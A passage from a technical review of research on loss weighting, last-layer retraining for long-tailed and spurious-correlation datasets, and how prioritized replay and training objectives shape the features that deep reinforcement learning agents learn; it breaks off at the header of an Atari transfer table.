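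For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues proved that the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin for any positive, bounded weights. The distance to that boundary shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, which helps to explain why the effect of the weights lasts so long. The constant in this bound is smaller when the weights favour examples close to the boundary, and such weights sped up training in their simulations. Prioritizing difficult examples can therefore speed up learning without changing the classifier that training converges to.

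Anything that stops the parameters from growing preserves the effect of the weights. L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, so it might hold a at 10 in the example above, which would keep the boundary at 0.22. Early stopping has a similar effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the size of the parameters. As this explanation predicts, Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the influence of the weights and dropout did not. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also preserved some of it, but they could not establish why.

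The weights also have a lasting effect when the network cannot classify every training example correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier cannot separate part of the data, the solution for that part depends on the weights no matter how long training continues. Data for reward-weighted regression are often like this, because an agent takes different actions in the same state and no policy can fit them all exactly. By contrast, a language model fine-tuned on a single answer to each question could eventually fit every answer exactly, and the effect of unequal positive weights should then fade.

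In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the experiment with cats and dogs, using weight ratios of up to 128:1 and three runs per setting. The effect of importance weighting disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also trained a linear classifier on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. Its boundary still depended on the importance weights after 10,000 epochs, in line with the theory.

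In the replication, L2 regularization preserved an effect of the weights only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When Vo removed up to 94% of one class and used weights to compensate, the weights made no difference, with or without regularization. Vo suggests that the varying size of the training set may be responsible, but did not test this.

Removing examples had a lasting effect in both studies. Networks trained on fewer dog images labelled fewer test images as dogs, and giving the remaining dog images extra weight did not correct this. In reward-based training, the effect of a soft weighting may fade with long training, but longer training does not restore examples that a hard filter has discarded.

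### Error-based sampling on rare digits

Schaul and colleagues tried prioritized sampling on a classifier in a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4, which left about 60 of each, and kept the test set balanced. One network sampled the remaining images uniformly. A second sampled them in proportion to their most recent error, with α = 1 and no importance-sampling correction. A third sampled uniformly but had its errors on the rare digits multiplied by 100, which gave it information about the imbalance that the others lacked.

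The network with prioritized sampling learned faster and classified new digits better than the uniform one, and it came close to the third network. Schaul and colleagues had expected this because errors on rare classes shrink more slowly, so sampling by error favors rare examples without using class sizes. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether prioritization produced better features for the rare digits or only made the last layer less likely to choose the common ones.

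### Long-tailed recognition

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, separated these two possibilities. Long-tailed data have a few common classes and many rare ones. Their main dataset, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes of photographs, with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class and a balanced test set. They compared several sampling rules, most of which choose class j with probability

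p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q

where n_j is the number of images in the class. With q = 1, every image is equally likely, as in ordinary training. With q = 0, every class is equally likely, so an image from the smallest class appears 256 times as often as one from the largest. Square-root sampling (q = 1/2) reduces this factor to 16. Progressive balancing starts with ordinary sampling and moves gradually to equal classes.

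The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. In the first four rows, the features and the last layer trained together. In the fifth, Kang and colleagues trained a network with ordinary sampling, froze its features, and trained a new last layer for 10 epochs with every class equally likely to be sampled.

| Training | Classes with over 100 images | Classes with 20 to 100 | Classes with under 20 | All classes |
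|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Equal classes | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Square-root sampling | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Progressive balancing | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, then a new last layer | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Balancing only the last layer helped more than balancing the whole network. Kang and colleagues also froze the features learned under each of the other sampling rules and gave those networks new last layers. The features from ordinary sampling gave the best accuracy, both overall and on the rare and medium-sized classes. Rebalancing the whole network had made the features worse but improved the last layer enough to raise overall accuracy.

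They found the same pattern when they took the network trained with ordinary sampling and trained it further with classes sampled equally. Accuracy was 49.5% when only the last layer could change, 48.9% when the last block of hidden layers could change too, and 46.3% when the whole network could change at the full learning rate. On the rarest classes, accuracy was 27.0% when only the last layer could change and 24.5% when the whole network could. One likely reason is that a network shown the same five images repeatedly starts to memorize them. It also gets less training on the common classes, whose variety helps it form features that apply widely.

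The main fault in the original last layer was the scale of its weights. The length of a class's list of readout weights (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) tended to be greater for classes with more images, so common classes received higher scores. Kang and colleagues divided each list by its length raised to the power 0.7, with no further training. A list that had been four times as long as another was then only 1.5 times as long. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 7.7% to 30.7%, and overall accuracy reached 49.4%. The network already had features that distinguished the rare classes, but its readout gave those features too little influence.

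Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report a similar experiment on text classification in *The Devil is the Classifier*. The task was to identify the relation between two people, places or things named in a sentence. They used BERT and a training set with 50 relations, the most common of which had about 100 times as many examples as the rarest. They trained the features with ordinary sampling, sampling each class equally often, or a reweighted loss, then froze them and trained a new last layer by each of the same three methods. Features from ordinary sampling did best with every method of training the last layer, but the balanced methods gave a better last layer for every set of features.

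When the whole network was trained together, the gain in the last layer outweighed the damage to the features. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.1 with ordinary sampling, 71.6 with equal classes and 71.7 with a reweighted loss. These scores alone could mislead a researcher into thinking that balancing had improved the representation. However, Yu and colleagues started from a pretrained model, whose features depended heavily on the text used in pretraining.

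### Misleading backgrounds

Long-tailed data contain too few examples of some classes. In other datasets, an easy but unreliable cue correlates with the label. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 images. Researchers usually report accuracy on the combination that the network classifies worst, because a network that relies on the background can still have high average accuracy.

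Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether such a network also learns features of the birds. A network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. A network whose training images all had matching backgrounds scored only 38.4% on the original test but 94.0% on grey. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on grey, which is hardly better. The networks had the features to recognize the birds but relied too much on the background when there was one.

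Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the features and trained a new last layer on a small, separate set of images with equal numbers from each group. They ran the same test on three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1% of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a network must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. In CivilComments, it must recognize toxic comments, which mention certain groups of people more often than other comments do. They compared last-layer retraining with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which trains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

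| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, then a new last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Group DRO resembles prioritized replay, but it reweights groups instead of transitions. On three of the four datasets, training a new last layer on features from ordinary training worked about as well as group DRO or better, which suggests that most of group DRO's benefit comes from the last layer. But this comparison does not measure the features that group DRO learned.

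Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether reweighting improves a network's features or only its last layer. They trained networks in the ordinary way, with group DRO, and with losses weighted by the size of each class or group, then gave every network a new last layer trained on balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new last layers, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, which included satellite images, chest X-rays and text, no reweighting method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points once every network had a new last layer.

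The best group DRO networks, however, gained almost nothing from a new last layer, because the one trained with group DRO already used their features nearly as well as possible. L2 regularization also mainly affected the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was replaced and the highest afterwards.

Pretraining weakens the evidence from Waterbirds. The networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues found that these pretrained features already gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% when they trained only the last layer on Waterbirds. Training the features on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9%, which left little for reweighting to improve. On CelebA, the satellite images and the X-rays, training on the task improved the features of every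 network they tried, so those comparisons are more informative. The choice of network and pretraining data mattered more than the training weights. A larger network with more pretraining reached 97.2% on Waterbirds with ordinary training and a new last layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining, on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of two other digits, one of two items of clothing, or a car or truck. The bottom half always matched the label, while the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

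When the top half always matched, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half from the hidden features when that half showed digits or clothes, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. When the top half matched in 99% of the images, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions. The 1% of mismatched images was enough for the networks to learn the harder feature, even for cars and trucks.

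The same may be true of filtered data. In the earlier green-door example, the filter left dangerous doors in about 0.6% of encounters. A network might still learn to recognize them if it trains long enough to fit those few cases. Removing every such case is riskier, especially when a simple cue predicts the right action in all the remaining data.

### Where a new last layer is not enough

Kirichenko and colleagues also took a network trained on ImageNet and tested it on images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin. The network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced raised the figure to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Most of the change therefore required different hidden layers, though it came from using new images rather than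 reweighting the original ones.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, got mixed results on medical images. They trained a network to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. For testing, they added patches to some of the malignant images.

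| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The new last layer recognized many more malignant lesions but misclassified more of the benign ones that had no patch. Part of this trade-off probably comes from class size. Benign lesions made up 88% of the training images, so the original network was biased toward classifying lesions as benign, and training the last layer on equal groups would remove that bias. The new layer was also trained on only 240 images.

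Le and colleagues then used activation maps to examine which parts of the image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to the patch and others to the lesion. A third, mixed group responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons, including those that responded only to patches, but it kept some of the mixed ones. The last layer can only scale a neuron's whole output, so it cannot keep a mixed neuron's response to the lesion and discard its response to the patch. The evidence consists of selected images, and Le and colleagues caution that the activation maps may be inaccurate. They did not test whether reweighting the whole network would have separated the two responses.

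Useful information may also disappear before it reaches the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) built the new readout from features selected across all layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a set of medical images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The medical gain is uncertain because it was about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so earlier layers seem to hold only a little extra information. Still, an experiment that probes only the last hidden layer may miss a feature that is present in an earlier one.

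The most recent challenge to Kang and colleagues' approach concerns the first stage of training. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained the features with Balanced Softmax. This loss adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score during training, but not at test time. If one class has 100 times as many images as another, the amount added to its score is larger by ln 100, or about 4.6, so the network must learn to score the rare class higher to compensate. The loss changes the error signal that reaches the hidden layers, but not how often each image appears in training.

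The table shows their results on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| First stage | Second stage | Classes with over 100 images | Classes with 20 or fewer | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | None | 65.9 | 9.9 | 37.3 |
| Ordinary loss | New last layer, ordinary loss | 64.7 | 14.8 | 39.6 |
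| Balanced Softmax | None | 61.9 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced Softmax | Retrained last layer, Balanced Softmax | 57.2 | 25.1 | 41.1 |

With features from Balanced Softmax, a retrained last layer reached 25.1% on the rarest classes, compared with 14.8% for the method of Kang and colleagues. The two methods also differed in their second stages, so the gap might not mean that a loss adjusted for class size produces better features, which would contradict the earlier finding. Terven and colleagues retrained the last layer on equal numbers of images from each class and also kept the Balanced Softmax term, so they corrected for class size twice. As a result, the last layer favours the rare class when an image fits a common class and a rare one equally well.

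The loss of accuracy on common classes is consistent with such a double correction. On ImageNet-LT, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 38.2% to 45.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 51.0% to 49.4%. Measuring how much the features contributed would require training the last layer in the same way on both sets of features, a comparison Terven and colleagues did not include.

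## Features in deep reinforcement learning agents: replay, reward and objective

Schaul and colleagues suggested that prioritized replay might improve an agent's features as well as its value estimates. If the hidden layers already represent a state well, training soon reduces the error in its value estimate, and the agent replays that state less often. Two states with similar representations but different values keep their errors for longer, so the agent replays them more. The extra training should push the hidden layers to separate the two states, if their observations differ and the network has enough capacity.

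Schaul and colleagues hypothesized this but did not test it. In the classifier experiments, reweighting mostly helped the last layer. The same may not be true of an agent, whose targets and data change as it learns.

### Why confused states keep their errors

Suppose two corridors look almost the same, but one leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. If the network represents them identically, its best prediction for both is 0.5, which leaves errors of +0.5 and −0.5. Because the representations are the same and the errors are opposite, the readout's updates from the two corridors cancel. The hidden layers can still learn from the pair because the inputs differ, so changing those layers can affect each corridor differently.

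A network can keep its errors on two confused states for a long time, even when it is able to separate them, because an update on one state also moves the prediction for the other. The size of that movement depends on how much the two states' gradients overlap. If the overlap is 1 for each corridor with itself and 0.99 between the two, training corrects an error that both corridors share at a rate of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. It corrects a difference between their errors at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 199 times slower.

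Prioritized replay partly compensates for this. If two transitions in a buffer have errors of 0.5 and the other 98 have errors of 0.01, sampling with α = 0.6 draws one of the high-error pair 18% of the time, compared with 2% under uniform replay. The importance-sampling correction removes some or all of this emphasis from the average update.

The hypothesis makes several predictions that researchers could test:

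- The transitions that keep a high priority should come mostly from states that the network represents alike but that have different values. If they come mostly from random rewards or moving targets, prioritized replay is spending its effort elsewhere.
- A probe for whatever distinguishes the confused states should become accurate after fewer updates with prioritized replay than with uniform replay. Equal accuracy at every checkpoint would count against the hypothesis.
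- The advantage should survive if researchers freeze both networks' hidden layers and train new readouts in the same way. If it disappears, prioritization had improved only the readout.
- Other things being equal, prioritization should help a neural network more than a lookup table, which stores a separate value for each state and has no features to improve.

### A chain of 50 states

Only the last of these predictions has had anything close to a test. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) compared a lookup table with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The task was a row of 50 states, where the agent starts at the left end and moves left or right at each step. Reaching the right end earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99.

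In the first experiments, the agent moved at random and only had to predict the value of each state. Its behaviour therefore stayed the same whatever it learned, so differences between replay methods could not come from differences in the experience they gathered. Panahi and colleagues compared uniform replay with three prioritized versions:

- plain prioritization, which samples in proportion to the TD error, with no exponent and no importance-sampling correction;
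- Schaul and colleagues' full method, with their usual settings and a small share of uniform samples;
- a version that uses a learned estimate of the average TD error in each state, so that a single random outcome has less influence on the priority.

With a lookup table, all three prioritized versions learned faster than uniform replay. Plain prioritization first sampled mostly the rewarded transition at the right end of the chain, then spread backwards, as intended.

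With a neural network, the full method and the average-error version had a smaller advantage over uniform replay. With plain prioritization, error rose sharply early in training before falling to the level of the other prioritized versions. Panahi and colleagues averaged these results over 30 runs and tried more than 50 combinations of learning rate, buffer size and batch size.

Prioritization thus helped the network less than it helped the table, the reverse of what the confused-states hypothesis suggests. This does not refute the hypothesis, because most of the benefit in the table comes from carrying the reward's value backwards quickly, and prioritization could have improved the network's features too little to offset the harm from the early spike. Panahi and colleagues measured value errors and sampling probabilities, not features.

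### Oversampling, overgeneralization and bootstrapping

Panahi and colleagues attribute the spike to a feedback loop. The rewarded transition has a large error at first, so the agent samples it heavily. The network raises its prediction for the last state, which also raises its predictions for nearby states because they share hidden layers. TD learning then bootstraps, using these inflated predictions as targets for the states before them. This creates new errors at those earlier states, and the agent oversamples their transitions as well.

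The effect can be strong in the extreme case where the network cannot tell any of the states apart and predicts the same value q for all of them. A random walk takes 2,550 steps on average to reach the end of this chain (if a move to the left from the first state leaves the agent where it is), so about one stored transition in 2,550 carries the reward. That transition has an error of 1 − q. Each of the others has a target of 0.99q and an error of only −0.01q, so it does little to keep q from rising.

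Under uniform replay, the updates balance when 1 − q = 2,549 × 0.01q, which gives q = 0.04. Plain prioritization also multiplies each update by the size of its error, so the balance becomes (1 − q)² = 2,549 × (0.01q)² and q rises to 0.66. The true value of the first state is about 0.002, and the value of a state halfway along the chain is about 0.03. The measured error weights states by how often the agent visits them, and a random walk spends most of its time near the left end, so an overestimate there contributes heavily to the error.

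A real network can learn to tell the states apart, so the inflation is temporary. Slowing the bootstrapping gives it more time to do so. DQN already does this with a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets and that the agent refreshes at intervals. In the extreme case above, with a target network that starts at zero, q rises only to about 0.02 before the first refresh and 0.04 before the second. It still ends at 0.66 if the states remain indistinguishable, but it rises much more slowly.

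Panahi and colleagues tested this remedy with plain prioritization. Refreshing the target network at every step, which is equivalent to having none, left the spike. Refreshing it every 100 steps reduced the spike, and at every 500 steps the predicted values along the chain looked much like those in the lookup table. The improvement over uniform replay was still minor, because a slowly refreshed target network also delays the spread of correct values.

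The success of a slower target network suggests that bootstrapping is a necessary part of the problem. Panahi and colleagues had also suggested that the network might use too much of its capacity on a few oversampled transitions, but slowing the target network changes neither the capacity nor the sampling rule.

Two other changes did not remove the spike. Panahi and colleagues regularly recalculated every priority in the buffer, as often as every 10 steps, so out-of-date priorities are not the main cause. They also prevented the same transition from appearing more than once in a batch. Without this restriction, a transition with 90% of the total priority would fill about seven places in a batch of eight. Avoiding repeats gave a small improvement with the lookup table but none with the network. Larger batches reduced the spike somewhat, though uniform replay remained better than plain prioritization.

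The loop may harm the features an agent learns, a risk that the original hypothesis leaves out. Two states that the network confuses are replayed more often because their errors are large, but errors can also be large because the targets are wrong. Training heavily on wrong targets may teach the hidden layers distinctions that the agent doesn't need later, or delay learning the useful ones. It is unknown whether this happened in the chain.

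### From prediction to control

The gains in prediction did not carry over when the agent had to choose its own actions. In the same chain, with a lookup table, uniform replay did better than plain prioritization and the average-error version, and about as well as Schaul and colleagues' full method. With a neural network, the methods showed no clear difference over 50 runs each.

Panahi and colleagues then trained DQN agents on four standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and walking along a cliff edge. Over 100 runs per method, no prioritized version learned faster than uniform replay on any of the problems. In the cliff task, where falling off brings a large penalty, the performance of agents with uniform replay sometimes collapsed late in training, while agents that prioritized by average error appeared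 more stable.

Results on larger tasks are more mixed. *Rainbow* (2017) combined prioritized replay with five other improvements to DQN and removed them one at a time. Removing prioritized replay caused one of the two largest drops in the median Atari score, and the complete agent did better than the version without it in 53 of 57 games. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) compared several replay rules on two tasks, with five runs each. In a maze with a locked door, the success rate after a million steps was 0.76 with prioritized replay and 0.20 with uniform replay. In the second task, the rates were 0.62 and 0.44.

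The same experiments also tested a priority that came from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, instead of from prediction errors. It raised the success rates to 1.00 and 0.88. Multiplying it by the TD error left the first rate unchanged and raised the second to 0.94. In these tasks, prediction error is evidently useful, but less so than an outside judgement of which experiences matter.

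Prioritized replay has often done badly on simulated robots. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) added it to SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour, and tested it on eight tasks with ten runs each. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 100. SAC averaged 68.6 with uniform replay and 48.7 with prioritized replay, although prioritized replay had the best score of any method on one task, a four-legged walker.

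Panahi and colleagues' null result therefore does not hold for every task. But a higher score could come from faster spread of reward information, different exploration or better features, and none of these comparisons separates the three.

### Sampling and network size

If prioritized replay works by separating states that the network confuses with each other, its benefit should depend on the network's capacity. Whether larger networks would benefit more or less is hard to predict, because a small network confuses more states but is also less able to separate them. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) varied both the training distribution and the network size. They used eight environments small enough to calculate the true values exactly, including mazes, a version of Blind Cliffwalk and a random graph.

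Fu and colleagues first removed sampling noise by training on every state and action at once, with different weightings. Small networks fell well short of the best value function they could represent. Like Lyle and Rowland, Fu and colleagues suggest this is because the network must also represent the intermediate value functions during training. The weightings that did best across network sizes were equal weights, weights proportional to the error, and weights that matched all the policies the agent had followed so far. All three spread training widely across states and actions, and wide coverage generally went with higher returns.

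In a second set of experiments, agents learned from samples in a replay buffer. The table gives the average return over the eight environments, from five runs, as a fraction of an expert policy's return.

| Training distribution | Two layers of 16 units | Two layers of 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Equal weight on every state and action | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Weight proportional to error | 0.17 | 0.33 |
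| Current policy's own visits | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial feature matching, by reweighting | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial feature matching, by sampling | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Prioritized replay improved on no reweighting by about the same amount with the smaller network (0.24) as with the larger one (0.26). Weighting by error without prioritized sampling made no difference with the smaller network but added 0.10 with the larger one. That would fit the idea that a network needs spare capacity to use the extra emphasis, but five runs and two network sizes are weak evidence.

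Adversarial feature matching, a method from Fu and colleagues, comes closer than prioritized replay to deliberately targeting confused states. A second network, the adversary, sets the training weights to make the value network's error as large as possible, but it must keep the average feature vector of the weighted data close to the average for the whole buffer.

If the two corridors have identical representations, the adversary can move weight from one to the other without changing the average feature vector, so the constraint does not limit it. If the value network predicts 0.5 for both, it is wrong about either corridor. If it shifts its prediction towards 1, the adversary moves the weight to the corridor worth 0. The network can only reduce the error the adversary can cause by representing the corridors differently. Moving weight then changes the average, so the constraint limits the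 adversary.

This method performed about as well as prioritized replay in the table. In the experiments without sampling noise, it especially helped very small networks, with four units per layer. It also improved TD3 on three simulated robots, where Fu and colleagues found that prioritized replay did not work well. These results make it more plausible that sampling can improve features when it targets confusion directly. But Fu and colleagues reported returns and did not check whether the representations of confused states had moved apart.

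### Dormant neurons and rank

No published study appears to have focused on directly comparing the features learned with prioritized and uniform replay, even in the recent work on how networks lose their ability to learn. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by training both kinds of agent on the same recorded data, saving checkpoints, and comparing probe accuracy, effective rank and dormant neurons. Several studies have measured these properties while changing something other than the replay method.

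In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) added six improvements to the Rainbow agent and removed each in turn, recording the effect on dormant neurons and other properties. The complete agent had fewer dormant neurons. The agent also used prioritized replay, with a mild α of 0.2, but they did not remove it, so its own effect remains unknown.

The best evidence on what causes dormant neurons comes from Sokar and colleagues. They trained an image classifier twice, once with fixed labels and once with labels reshuffled at intervals. Dormant neurons became less common with fixed labels and more common with changing ones, jumping in number at each reshuffle. They then trained a value-learning agent on a fixed set of recorded games, so its behaviour could not affect its data. The number of dormant neurons still grew, and it fell only when they also replaced the agent's moving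 targets with fixed random ones.

Moving targets therefore seem to matter more than changing data. Prioritized replay could worsen or reduce their effect. Transitions whose targets have just changed have large errors, so prioritization exposes the network to more of that movement, but it may also help the network catch up with each change sooner. Sokar and colleagues also found that more updates per step of experience led to more dormant neurons, which suggests that repeating old data is itself harmful.

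Other researchers have changed how much weight recent experience gets. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace the loss of learning ability to two causes, one of which is a fall in the rank of the matrix of gradient overlaps between states. These are the same overlaps that made the two corridors hard to separate. If the corridors' gradients are identical, their 2 × 2 matrix contains four ones and has rank 1, and no small update can move their predictions apart. Randomly initialized networks almost never start with a rank-deficient matrix, but an agent starts each new phase of training with the network from the last phase, which may have one.

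The other cause is that old data dilutes new data. In a buffer that keeps everything, the newest of 1,000 episodes makes up a thousandth of the data. If the network already fits the older data and the targets have not moved, the initial gradient is about a thousandth of what the new episode alone would produce. To counter this, Wu and colleagues sample each transition in proportion to a weight that falls linearly with age, down to a fixed minimum. A transition halfway through the decay period has half the weight of a new one. They tested the method with TD3, Double DQN and SAC, and reported higher scores and less loss of learning ability, measured from the size of the gradients reaching each neuron.

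Prioritized replay may share some of this benefit because it gives every new transition the highest priority so far. Schaul and colleagues also noticed that recent transitions tend to have larger errors, since the agent has had less time to correct them. This benefit concerns the network's ability to form features later, not which features it forms.

Lee and colleagues increased the influence of recent experience differently, by multiplying each reward by a slowly growing factor before storing it. At a rate of 2% per 100,000 steps, the factor reaches 1.8 after 3 million steps. Older rewards keep their smaller factor, so recent transitions have more influence on the updates, and gradients grow over training instead of fading.

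Higher rates of this "inflation" led to fewer dormant neurons, but not always to better performance. On the 0–100 scale, SAC averaged 68.6 without inflation, 81.3 at 2% and 46.6 at 10%, the rate with the fewest dormant neurons. Lee and colleagues also tried resetting neurons or whole layers, which generally reduced dormancy even more but didn't consistently raise scores. So even if prioritized replay changed the number of dormant neurons, that would be weak evidence of whether its features were better.

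### Grouping states by value or by action

Replay weights determine which examples an agent trains on most, but its features may depend more on its objective, which determines what it must predict about those examples. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares DQN with PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a policy directly to favour actions that did better than expected, and also trains a critic to estimate values. Unlike DQN, it learns only from fresh data and has no replay buffer.

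Both agents learned to find the goal in a simulated labyrinth, modelled on one that neuroscientists had used to study mice. The route to the goal has six forks. The two networks had the same hidden layers and received the same overhead images. After training, Halvagal and colleagues recorded each network's activations at every position in the maze and measured the cosine similarity between the activations for different pairs of positions.

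They looked at two kinds of pairs of positions. In the first kind, both positions have the same best action, such as "go left". In the second kind, the positions are symmetric in the task, meaning that relabeling the positions and actions makes one equivalent to the other. For example, in a square of four rooms with the goal in the top right, the top left and bottom right rooms are symmetric. Both are one step from the goal, but the best action is "right" from the top left room and "up" from the bottom right room.

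DQN represented symmetric positions similarly and showed little extra similarity between positions that shared only a best action. PPO showed the opposite pattern. The difference was visible before either agent reached its best performance.

Grouping by symmetry and grouping by best action overlap, which could have confounded the result. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Among the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so a network that groups symmetric positions will also show some grouping by action. But only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were symmetric, so PPO's grouping by action cannot be a by-product of grouping by symmetry.

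Discounting may explain why the objectives differ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a position 10 steps from the goal has a value of 0.914. Taking one step in the wrong direction and then returning lowers the total to 0.895, a difference of 2%. A position 50 steps away has a value of 0.611. A value network can therefore remove most of its error by recognizing how far away the goal is, since the choice of action changes the value only slightly. A policy network only has to choose the action, so two positions that both call for "left" need the same output whether the goal is 10 steps away or 50.

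One limit of the experiment is that DQN may have learned features for value and not for symmetry as such. Symmetric positions have equal values, and Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, a good encoding of value groups positions the same way the symmetries do.

### Objective or data collection

To test whether DQN's use of replay or its objective explained the difference, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with a neural version of SARSA, which learns values, as DQN does, but from on-policy data, as PPO does. The SARSA agent grouped positions by symmetry, as DQN did, and only weakly by action. If replay were responsible for DQN's features, the SARSA agent should have resembled PPO instead.

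The SARSA control is good evidence that the objective matters more than whether an agent uses replay, though it did not match the main experiment exactly. Halvagal and colleagues trained SARSA in a smaller labyrinth with four levels of forks and gave it extra reward for getting closer to the goal, to help it learn. The extra reward changes the values the network has to fit. They also retrained DQN and PPO in the smaller labyrinth, and the difference between those two remained.

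The SARSA result suggests that two value-learning agents with different replay rules will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a policy-learning agent. It does not show that replay weights are unimportant, because SARSA differs from DQN in having no replay, whereas prioritized and uniform replay draw different samples from the same buffer. In the two-room example, changing the sampling weights changed which feature a small network learned while the objective stayed the same.

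Results from two other environments were similar but weaker. Neither environment has an exact list of symmetries, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirror images as a substitute. In the pole-balancing task, both agents formed similar representations of states in which they chose the same action, but only DQN also showed extra similarity between mirror-image states. In the video game Pong, DQN represented mirror-image states only slightly more similarly than random pairs, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

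Reward-weighted regression and filtered behaviour cloning are policy objectives, since they train a network to predict actions. If the pattern in the labyrinth holds more generally, these methods should favour features that group states by the action to take. Filtered behaviour cloning might do so more strongly than PPO does, because it has no critic whose training would push the features to encode value.

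If a filter keeps only the successful walks through the labyrinth, a position 10 steps from the goal and one 50 steps away may both carry the label "left" with a weight of 1. The loss then does not require the network to distinguish them. With a value loss, prioritized replay would keep resampling the two positions until the network predicted different values for them.

This is an inference, and nobody appears to have run the labyrinth experiment with reward-weighted imitation. Some versions of the method would probably behave differently. Advantage-weighted regression also trains a value network, and if the value network and the policy share hidden layers, those layers receive training signals from both. In PPO, where the two did share layers, the policy's signal dominated. A policy that takes a target return as an extra input, as RvS does, might need to represent how much reward can still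 be obtained.

### What a reward-trained network leaves out

A network trained for one objective may not represent information that another objective would need. PPO's critic offers slight evidence of this. It had to estimate values from hidden layers it shared with the policy, and its estimates were less accurate than DQN's, even though both agents solved the maze. Similarity scores alone would be weaker evidence, because two positions can have very similar activations overall and still differ in a small component that a linear probe could read. PPO may therefore contain more information about value than its grouping of positions suggests.

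The clearest test of the features is whether they help with a new task. In Wang and colleagues' maze experiments, agents that started with a network trained on a single goal did worse on other goals than agents that started from scratch. Halvagal and colleagues tested transfer between three Atari games. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layers, and continued training on another game. The table compares scores late in training on the second game, averaged over three runs, for agents with and without earlier training on the first.

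| First game | Second game | DQN, without → with first game | PPO, without → with first game |
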